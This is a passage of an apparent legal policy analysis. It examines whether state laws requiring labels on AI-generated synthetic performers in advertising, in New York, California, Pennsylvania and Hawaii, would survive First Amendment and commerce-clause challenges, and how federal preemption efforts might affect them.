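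The label's accuracy is harder to establish in borderline cases. If a studio records an actor's movements and uses AI to give her an invented face, "no human performer is depicted" would mislead viewers about how the studio made the ad, because she performed every gesture. The alternative phrase also leaves out her part in it. Some courts have refused to apply *Zauderer* to statements that are literally true but misleading, and an advertiser in this position could ask a court to do the same. It would probably win relief only for its own ad.

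A more ambitious argument is that the label is not "uncontroversial." People disagree bitterly about whether AI should replace actors, so an advertiser could compare the label to California's abortion notice. But the label doesn't make the advertiser take a side in that dispute. In a 2019 case on mobile phones, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and Hawaii, declined to treat a factual statement as controversial just because it was connected to a controversial issue.

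Critics of the pricing law say that even a true statement can act as a warning. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, compares the law's algorithm label to the labels on cigarettes. Viewers might likewise take "synthetic performer" as a sign that something is wrong with the advertised product. This argument has more force against a label that says a product is harmful than against California's performer label, which contains no opinion about AI or the advertiser. The trade group NetChoice is challenging a California law that does require a label about harm, in the form of mental health warnings on social media. Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* reports NetChoice's argument that the state cannot make services "act as a mouthpiece".

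Advertisers may have a stronger case if they argue more narrowly that *Zauderer* covers only facts about the product. The disclosure in *Zauderer* was about the lawyer's own terms, and a price label is about the price. A synthetic-performer label is about the ad, since using a synthetic performer to advertise a detergent doesn't change the detergent. If courts accept this argument, the states will have to pass the stricter test.

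A recent California case suggests a broader view. AB 2013 requires AI developers to publish summaries of the data they used to train their models. Judge Jesus Bernal denied a request by Elon Musk's company xAI to block the law on 4 March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The court treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help the public decide whether to use a model, according to an excerpt on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). California could similarly argue that some shoppers choose between companies partly by whether they hire real people.

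*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later. A supporting brief, *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026), urges the court to apply *Zauderer*. If the court does, SB 1050 will be easier to defend.

### Deception or curiosity

*Zauderer* allowed a required disclosure that prevented deception. The states can argue that viewers who mistake a generated woman for a real one are plainly deceived. Advertisers can reply that the mistake harms no one and that viewers who want to know are merely curious.

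That reply is especially important in New York because of a 1996 Second Circuit decision, *International Dairy Foods v. Amestoy*. Vermont had required labels on milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone. The state relied on consumers' wish to know how their milk was produced, and did not claim that the hormone made it unsafe. The court decided that consumer curiosity alone was not a strong enough reason to make dairies speak.

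A detergent company could make much the same argument. Its product is identical with or without the synthetic performer, just as the milk was, and New York requires the label even on ads that don't mislead anyone about the product. In a statement quoted by the Associated Press, Governor Hochul called the label a "simple, honest disclosure" that protects consumers, but she did not say what it protects them from.

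But New York has a good argument that its law differs from the milk labeling in *Amestoy*. A synthetic performer is made to look like a real person, so an unlabeled ad can give viewers a false impression in a way that an unlabeled milk carton didn't. The Second Circuit also narrowed *Amestoy* in 2001, when it upheld Vermont's labels on light bulbs containing mercury and said the milk decision applied only where a state had no interest beyond satisfying consumers' curiosity.

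New York would still need to show a real problem. Pavão's experiment with AI images suggests that many viewers will be mistaken about synthetic performers, but it doesn't show that this changes what they buy. A good survey of shoppers would help the state more than another study of how convincing the images are.

*Amestoy* is less of an obstacle for California because it does not bind courts there. In the 2019 phone case, the Ninth Circuit allowed Berkeley to make shops tell customers about federal radiation guidelines, and accepted that a city could require a factual disclosure for reasons other than preventing deception. The state still needs a substantial reason. The Senate Judiciary Committee thought California probably had one, partly because synthetic performers can look impossibly perfect. That reason is more convincing for face cream ads than for mortgage ads.

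### When a label takes up too much of an ad

A law requiring an accurate label can still be unconstitutional if it is too burdensome. San Francisco required ads for sugary drinks to carry a health warning covering 20% of the ad. The Ninth Circuit blocked the requirement in 2019, after evidence that a warning half the size would work as well.

A caption on a 30-second video is far from that limit. When TechNet complained about SB 1050 in June, the longer of the bill's two phrases had 55 characters. The legislature later dropped the word "digital", so the phrases now have 47 and 30 characters. New York lets advertisers use an even shorter label. A tiny banner could still be a problem, although one with room for any text could hold "AI-generated performer".

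If any part of SB 1050 fails, its application to very short audio ads seems the most likely. The label takes two or three seconds to read aloud, which is 13–20% of a 15-second radio spot. That is close to the share that was too large in the San Francisco case, and a spoken label can't be shrunk like a written one. In a 30-second spot, the share falls to 7–10%. California could also point out that it accepts similar wording, so advertisers could use a shorter label.

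### How SB 1050 prepares for a lawsuit

SB 1050's drafters wrote its findings to match the Supreme Court's tests. The original bill's phrase "substantial interest in knowing" takes "substantial" from *Central Hudson*, which uses the word to describe the kind of reason a state needs, and "purely factual" comes from *Zauderer*. According to MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026), the signed statute contains the finding that the label is "necessary to prevent deceptive or misleading advertising practices".

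These statements help the state's lawyers explain the law, but a judge won't accept that a label is factual or necessary just because the legislature said so. The findings also fit poorly with the labeling duty, which applies even to ads that mislead nobody about the product. TechNet's proposal to limit the label to material deception would have made the law much easier to defend.

The bill also had a severability clause, meant to keep the rest of the law in force if a court struck down one part. A judge might use it to strike the requirement for radio ads or the suggested wording and keep the label on video. Courts sometimes divide disclosure rules. The Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses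 Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The clause would be little use if the main duty were struck down, because the remaining provisions would have nothing to enforce.

### Whether protecting actors weakens the case

Some supporters of the New York and California laws openly hoped to protect actors' jobs. Courts rarely strike down a law because legislators had a second motive, but advertisers can cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using pharmacy records in their marketing. The legislature's findings showed that it wanted to make brand-name drug marketing less effective.

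An advertiser could use Senator Ashby's remark about "disallowing AI to replace real people" in a similar way. SB 1050's findings would help the advertiser less, because they mention only consumers. Another difference is that Vermont restricted speech, while California lets advertisers show as many synthetic performers as they like.

A label that helps a group of workers also has some legal support. In 2014 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld country-of-origin labels on meat. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, wrote separately that the government could use such labels to support American farmers, because shoppers who see them often choose American products. SAG-AFTRA hopes AI labels will help human actors in roughly the same way. However, Kavanaugh relied on the long history of country-of-origin labels, and AI labels have no comparable history.

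In New York, the motive of protecting jobs could even help the state, because *Amestoy* applies only to laws whose sole purpose is to satisfy curiosity. The state's lawyers might still hesitate to use that motive, because they would have to argue that the label helps actors by putting viewers off AI performers. That argument makes the label sound much less like neutral information.

### The industry's objection and the best reply

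The advertising industry argued that SB 1050 "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech", MediaPost reported. The word "ordinary" matters because a state would have little trouble defending a label on a fake doctor's endorsement, but SB 1050 also covers an AI-generated family eating breakfast silently in a mortgage ad. In August, TechNet called this a "warning label attached to ordinary creative content". Hired actors also routinely mislead viewers about who they are, and the state requires no caption for them unless they pose as real customers.

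The best reply is that the Constitution protects advertising for its "informational function", as the Senate Judiciary Committee noted, quoting *Central Hudson*. A label adds a true fact without removing anything from the ad. The mortgage company can keep the family, the script and every claim it wanted to make.

This reply answers the complaint that the state is censoring ads, but it is less effective against the complaint about actors. The state has to explain why viewers need to know that a performer is AI-generated but not that one was hired. It can argue that viewers expect actors in commercials but don't yet expect people who have never existed, though that may become less true as synthetic performers become familiar.

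### Pennsylvania's easier position

Act 99 is the easiest of the label laws to defend if courts read it narrowly. A restaurant that uses AI to show twice as much shrimp in an ad for its fried rice is misleading customers, and a state can ban misleading ads, so it can surely require a label on them. Pennsylvania's statement would take about five seconds to say aloud, a third of a short radio spot, but an advertiser doesn't have to include it if the ad describes the product accurately.

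Under the broad reading, even an accurate AI picture would need a label. Pennsylvania would then have to argue that customers are deceived when they mistake the picture for a photograph, which would reopen the dispute over whether consumer curiosity can justify a required label. Courts prefer to read laws in ways that avoid constitutional doubt, which is another reason to expect the narrow reading.

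A restaurant might also argue that "false consumer perception" is too vague to obey. Judges usually tolerate more vagueness in business regulation than in rules on political speech, and Pennsylvania's advertisers already have to follow a general ban on misleading ads.

### What the election-deepfake rulings mean for ads

Two federal judges have rejected political deepfake laws that included labeling provisions. Hawaii's Act 191 banned recklessly distributing deceptive AI-generated or digitally altered election material in election years. Distributors could avoid liability by adding a disclaimer. In a video, it had to stay on screen throughout, in letters as large as the largest text. The satirical website The Babylon Bee and a Hawaii resident, Dawn O'Brien, sued. O'Brien wanted to post an AI image of Governor Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels".

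Judge Shanlyn Park ruled for the plaintiffs on 30 January 2026, three days before Hawaii's law was due to apply again. She permanently blocked the law, according to *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (Calvert, 2026). *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2026) applied strict scrutiny. Park agreed that honest elections are a compelling interest, but found that Hawaii had not shown that fact-checking, voter education and existing laws such as defamation would be inadequate. Hawaii had objected that education would cost more, and she answered that a state cannot sacrifice speech for efficiency.

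California had already lost a similar case over AB 2839, which a judge first blocked in October 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) permanently barred the state from enforcing the law against the plaintiffs. The required disclaimer was so large that it could fill the screen, and the judge wrote that on parody it would "kill the joke". He also found the law too vague, after the state's lawyer took no position on whether it covered the Kamala Harris parody that had started the case. The severability clause didn't save the law, because the parts that might have survived would have singled out candidates and satirists. In August 2025, the same judge struck down a companion law on platforms under a federal statute that protects websites, so that ruling offers little guidance on labels.

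These cases are a poor guide to how courts would treat a required label on an ordinary commercial, such as one for detergent. Both judges applied strict scrutiny because the laws regulated political speech, and both cited a rule that even a simple transparency law gets strict scrutiny if it compels *noncommercial* speech. Courts give political speech the strongest protection partly because officials have a reason to suppress their critics. In most commercials, a label also would not spoil a joke.

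The rulings still suggest a legal risk for California. The judge in the AB 2839 case concluded that a burdensome disclaimer can fail First Amendment review even if it is accurate, relying partly on the sugary drinks decision, which involved ordinary advertising.

They matter more for Hawaii's Act 247, the consent law. It restricts what people can publish, so *Zauderer* does not apply. Its rule for ads is probably constitutional, because it resembles publicity laws that states have had for generations. The Supreme Court accepted such a claim in 1977, when a human cannonball sued a television station for broadcasting his whole act. Unauthorized celebrity ads also tend to deceive viewers by implying an endorsement.

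But Act 247 also covers harmful imitations that don't advertise anything, and a court could apply strict scrutiny to those. Hawaii's best argument would be that the act exempts parody and gives the right to sue mainly to the person imitated. AB 2839 let almost anyone who received a deepfake sue, and the California judge suggested that limiting lawsuits to candidates who suffered actual harm might have been more acceptable.

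### Whether one state can regulate a national ad

An advertiser might also argue that New York and California are in effect regulating commercials nationwide. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states cannot discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden them excessively.

*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) makes this argument hard to win. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. The state imports nearly all its pork, and farmers in other states would bear most of the cost. The Supreme Court upheld the law. It held that a state law is not invalid merely because it changes how businesses operate elsewhere, and the producers had not claimed that California favored its own farmers.

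The label laws treat in-state and out-of-state advertisers alike, and adding a caption costs far less than rebuilding a pig farm, the kind of burden at issue in National Pork Producers Council v. Ross. The justices in that case disagreed about when a court can weigh a law's burdens against its local benefits, so an advertiser could still try to show that the burden of labeling is excessive. Its best chance would be a case in which New York tried to penalize an ad that never reached the state. Section 396-b doesn't expressly limit the label to ads shown in New York, but a court would probably read that limit into it. Congress could displace the state rules, but only by passing a law.

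### Who could sue, and when

News outlets do not seem to have reported a lawsuit against any of the four laws by early December 2026, though a smaller case could have gone unnoticed. A company that the state accuses of omitting a label could also raise the First Amendment in its defense.

People can challenge a speech law before they are penalized if they plan to do something it arguably forbids and face a credible threat of enforcement, as Park explained in the Babylon Bee case. O'Brien qualified even though she intended to hold back her posts. A company that wants to run an ad with an unlabeled synthetic performer in California could therefore sue before January. A trade group could also sue for its members. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis lists the American Advertising Federation, the 4As and the Association of National Advertisers as opposing SB 1050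 outright.

Advertisers have reasons to hesitate before challenging a label requirement in court. Adding a caption costs much less than litigating a constitutional case, and few brands would want to be known for fighting to hide that their spokeswoman is AI-generated. The retailers' appeal in New York and xAI's in California may also settle which First Amendment test applies, without advertisers having to pay for a case of their own.

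## The missing federal rule and the states that may follow

Federal law already forbids most of the misleading ads that Pennsylvania's Act 99 covers, but it has no general rule that advertisers must label a person who doesn't exist. Supporters of state AI laws often say that states are acting because the federal government has not, which is only partly true for advertising. Joe Ciresi, who chairs the Pennsylvania House's technology committee, said in April 2026 that Washington had "abandoned efforts to regulate the technology", according to Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Committee advances legislation to inform the public on safe AI use*.

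### What federal law already covers

A hotel that uses AI to double the apparent size of its pool is probably already violating Section 5 of the FTC Act.

Since 2023, the FTC's endorsement guides have also treated a figure that only appears to be a person as a possible endorser. If a hotel pays for a post by the virtual influencer Lil' Miquela, the FTC expects the post to disclose the payment, but the guides don't separately require the post to disclose that she isn't human.

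The FTC's rule on reviews and testimonials, in force since October 2024, is stronger because it is binding. A business may not create a testimonial that misrepresents whether the customer exists or used the product, or what her experience was. A knowing violation carries a penalty of up to $53,088, more than ten times New York's highest penalty for a missing label.

The rule also covers celebrity testimonials. A drinks company could break it by having a digital replica of a retired tennis champion say he drinks its lemonade every day when he has never tasted it.

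Most of the FTC's AI cases have concerned companies that exaggerated what their AI products could do. In 2025, for example, it accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when testing showed 53% accuracy on general writing. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, and Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) describe the agency's earlier AI work similarly. No FTC case appears to have penalized an advertiser merely for leaving a synthetic performer unlabeled.

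The cases also offer little legal guidance. None seems to have led to a decision on the merits by a court, the FTC or its administrative law judge, according to TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026). In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce detailed fake reviews, partly because it thought the order burdened AI innovation.

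### What federal law lacks

None of these rules requires a label on a computer-generated woman pouring detergent in an ad unless the FTC can show that shoppers care whether she is real. New York and California have filled that gap.

Federal law also gives people no general right to stop digital replicas of themselves. The tennis champion could sue under the Lanham Act, because viewers would probably think he had endorsed the lemonade. A school librarian whose face an advertiser copied would have a much weaker case, because strangers who saw the ad wouldn't recognize her as endorsing anything. State publicity laws dealt with much of this problem before generative AI, so Hawaii filled a smaller gap than New York and California did.

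### The executive order against state AI laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, the day Governor Hochul signed New York's label law. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and directs federal agencies to oppose state laws that conflict with that policy, but it does not itself cancel any state law.

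The part of the order closest to advertising requires the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list must include laws that may compel AI developers or "deployers" to disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution. The order doesn't define "deployer", but the term might cover a detergent company that uses AI to generate a spokeswoman for its ads, so officials could try to list the New York and California labeling requirements. Only a court could decide that those requirements were unconstitutional.

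On 9 January 2026, the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). On 24 April, the department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI’s fight against Colorado’s AI bias law* (2026) reported that this was the first time the federal government had directly joined a case against a state AI law. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that Colorado's law was the only state law the executive order singled out.

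The department argued that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). That argument would not help challenge a label on synthetic performers, which has nothing to do with treating groups of people differently. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists vagueness and the burden on interstate commerce among the arguments in xAI's own complaint. An advertiser could borrow those two more easily. The department does not appear to have challenged any of the four advertising laws.

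The Commerce Department had until 11 March to publish its list of state laws and a notice restricting broadband funding for states with laws on that list. The Washington Legal Foundation reported that the department had published neither by 22 June. The funding comes from a $42.45 billion federal program. About $21 billion of that is going toward building networks, according to S&P Global, and the order threatens only funds for other purposes.

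The order also contains a threat that could matter more: agencies may consider making other grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce a listed law while it receives the money. If New York made that promise, its label law would have little practical effect, because private people have no clear right to sue under it. If Hawaii did, the tennis champion could probably still sue for himself.

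The order also calls for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. The time allowed for that work doesn't start until Commerce publishes its list. A standard for models would not necessarily apply to a furniture company that uses a model to make a commercial.

The FTC published a proposed policy statement on 1 July, more than three months late. The agency argues that a company deceives users if it secretly steers an AI system away from accurate answers to serve another goal, such as an ideological one. It also says the federal scheme preempts, or displaces, a state law to the extent that the two conflict, and again uses Colorado as its example. Commissioners approved the proposal 2–0, and the public could comment until 31 July. The FTC had apparently not adopted a final version by early December.

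The FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is aimed at companies that market AI systems, according to its official summary. Most advertisers only use such systems. A label law also doesn't require anyone to deceive consumers, so an advertiser can obey both it and Section 5. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) says that even if the FTC's theory is right, state transparency laws can arguably coexist with truthful disclosures to users.

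The law firm adds that a state law can also be preempted if it obstructs the purpose of a federal one. That would be hard to argue against an AI label. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that the FTC's own remedy for hidden steering is a prominent disclosure. New York and California ask advertisers for much the same thing.

Many observers also doubt how far an FTC policy statement can go in preempting state laws. *A View from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that such a statement is nonbinding and cannot create new preemptive effect. Jung (2026), in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, reaches a similar conclusion for TechFreedom, a technology policy group. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) told the FTC that it cannot displace state AI laws when Congress has not done so. The privacy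 group EPIC contends that no president or agency can, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). For now, an advertiser would be unwise to drop a label because of the executive order or anything agencies have done under it.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could override the state laws, but any bill it doesn't pass before the current session ends on 3 January 2027 will expire. The existing bills are therefore mainly useful as guides to what members may propose in the next Congress. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026).

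The NO FAKES Act, a bipartisan bill reintroduced in April 2025, would give people a federal right to control realistic replicas of their voice and likeness. It has not become law. It would not affect labels on synthetic performers, who by definition aren't recognizable as real people, or Pennsylvania's label on misleading product images.

The bill overlaps most with Hawaii's Act 247. As introduced, it would displace state claims about digital replicas in expressive works, except those under laws that existed on 2 January 2025, and Act 247 is too recent to qualify. The champion could probably still sue in Hawaii over a lemonade commercial, because an ad is not usually considered an expressive work, but he might lose a state claim over a film.

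The bill would also protect performers better than Act 247 by limiting licenses to replicate a living adult to ten years and requiring them to include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. An actress who signed a vague, permanent release in 2015 would have a stronger argument that it didn't cover a digital replica.

The COPIED Act, reintroduced in April 2025 but not yet law, would create standards for information about where digital content came from and require AI tools to let users attach that information. This would help people trace an image, but it would not require a mortgage company to label an ad that shows an AI-generated family.

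In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed using broadband money to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Cantwell, a leading opponent, wrote in the memo *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the plan used $500 million in new funding to put conditions on the whole $42.45 billion program. Such a broad condition might have prevented New York from enforcing its label requirement, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the plan from a budget bill.

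A House draft from June 2026 was much narrower. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan wanted to override some state laws for three years. The draft covered laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A sofa maker that uses AI to generate a person for a commercial isn't developing an AI model, so the draft would probably have left all four advertising laws in place.

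It might still have made them harder to enforce. If the hidden-mark requirement in California's AI Transparency Act had counted as targeting AI development, prosecutors could have lost some of their evidence that a performer is synthetic.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is also unlikely to affect advertisers. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes it as a framework for overseeing frontier AI, the most advanced models. Trahan's revised version would not override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

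A Senate draft reported in September carries more risk for the states. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Its effect on advertising would depend on how it defined an AI law. New York could argue that section 396-b regulates ads and covers conventional computer graphics as well as AI. Pennsylvania would have more trouble making that case because its act applies only to AI content.

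### The case for one national rule

Advertising is unusually well suited to a national standard because so many commercials run in every state. A national label could also be much shorter than the 17-word one that combines the wording for New York, California and Pennsylvania.

*CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) makes this argument for the technology industry in general. Companies face different definitions, obligations and enforcement standards in each state, which raises their costs and makes the law less certain. The executive order adds that a patchwork of state laws is hardest on start-ups. That seems right for advertising too, since a small mattress company is less likely than a large one to have a lawyer check its videos.

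The industry is partly responsible for the differences between state laws, though. CCIA itself helped write Hawaii's law, and trade groups that win different concessions in different states will end up with different laws.

Overriding state laws also doesn't create a national standard. If Congress only barred states from requiring labels, advertisers would have one rule to follow, but viewers would have no general right to know that a performer was synthetic. Congress would have to enact its own labeling requirement to give advertisers a single rule and viewers that right.

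Spam email offers a precedent. California's strict law against unsolicited commercial email was due to take effect on 1 January 2004. Weeks before that date, Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which overrode most state laws on commercial email but preserved their rules against falsehood and deception. A similar federal law on AI ads would probably displace the New York and California label requirements, which apply even to honest ads. Pennsylvania's law would have a good chance of surviving.

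### The case for letting states act first

In April, Pennsylvania's House technology committee approved Representative Haddock's House Resolution 425 and sent it to the full House on the same day as House Bill 95, the broader advertising bill. The resolution urges Congress and the White House to suspend efforts to impose a moratorium on state AI laws, and reaffirms Pennsylvania's right to make its own. It would not bind Congress even if the House adopted it, but it shows that Pennsylvania legislators were thinking about federal preemption six months before Act 99 became law.

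Ciresi argued that Washington was neither regulating AI nor letting states do so. Governor Hochul likewise said New York was "setting the rules of the road", ABC News reported. Their best evidence is how little Congress has passed. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported in June that federal legislation had stalled while states passed narrower laws, often about places where people encounter AI without knowing it. Commercials with synthetic performers fit that description.

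States can also keep enforcing consumer law when federal priorities change. Frankfurt Kurnit warns that FTC commissioners may follow the president's priorities more closely when he can remove them at will, which would make the agency's policies less consistent over time. The president can't remove a state attorney general, although elections can change a state's priorities too.

A common argument for state action is that Congress can learn from the results. So far, it can learn little from the label laws, because nobody seems to be counting the labels or measuring whether viewers notice them. If New York's law in effect becomes the national rule in the meantime, New York's legislature will be making rules for viewers in 49 other states who did not elect it.

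### States that may follow

Federal pressure has not stopped state legislation. States passed 145 AI-related laws in 2025, up by more than half from the previous year, S&P Global reports. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that 29 states enacted AI laws in the first half of 2026, and suggests that federal efforts may have reduced the number of states passing AI laws without greatly reducing the number of laws.

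Few of these laws concern synthetic performers. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes California as the second state, after New York, to address synthetic performers in advertising. ArentFox Schiff says commentators have reported discussions of similar legislation in Illinois, Texas and Washington, but it identifies no bills. Texas held no regular session in 2026, and all three states will have new sessions in January 2027.

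Unsuccessful proposals in the states that have already acted could also return, but their sponsors would have to introduce them again:

| State | Proposal | Position in December 2026 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Texas, Washington | Reported discussions | No bill identified | New York's performer label |
| Hawaii | Label on synthetic performers | Dropped from the bill that became Act 247 | First New York's, then a narrower rule on deception |
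| California | SB 1146, on AI doctors in health ads | Expired with the session | A label that also covers digital replicas |
| Pennsylvania | House Bill 95 | Expired with the session | A label on AI imagery, even if accurate |

New York's definition of a synthetic performer is the part of its law that has spread most easily. California adopted a version of it, along with New York's exemptions for expressive works and translation and its protection for media that carry other companies' ads.

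California left out the actual-knowledge requirement and the audio exemption, and covered only prominent performers. A third state could combine these features differently, for example by requiring labels on background crowds and radio voices whether or not the advertiser knew they were synthetic.

Consent laws like Hawaii's have spread further. Tennessee extended its publicity law to voice imitations in 2024, and Illinois's has covered digital replicas since 2025. States can adopt such laws more easily because most already recognize some right of publicity and need only update it.

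No other state has clearly copied Pennsylvania's approach yet, but business groups in Pennsylvania and California have preferred a label limited to deceptive content. If Illinois or Washington introduces a bill based on New York's, advertisers will probably propose Pennsylvania's wording as the alternative.
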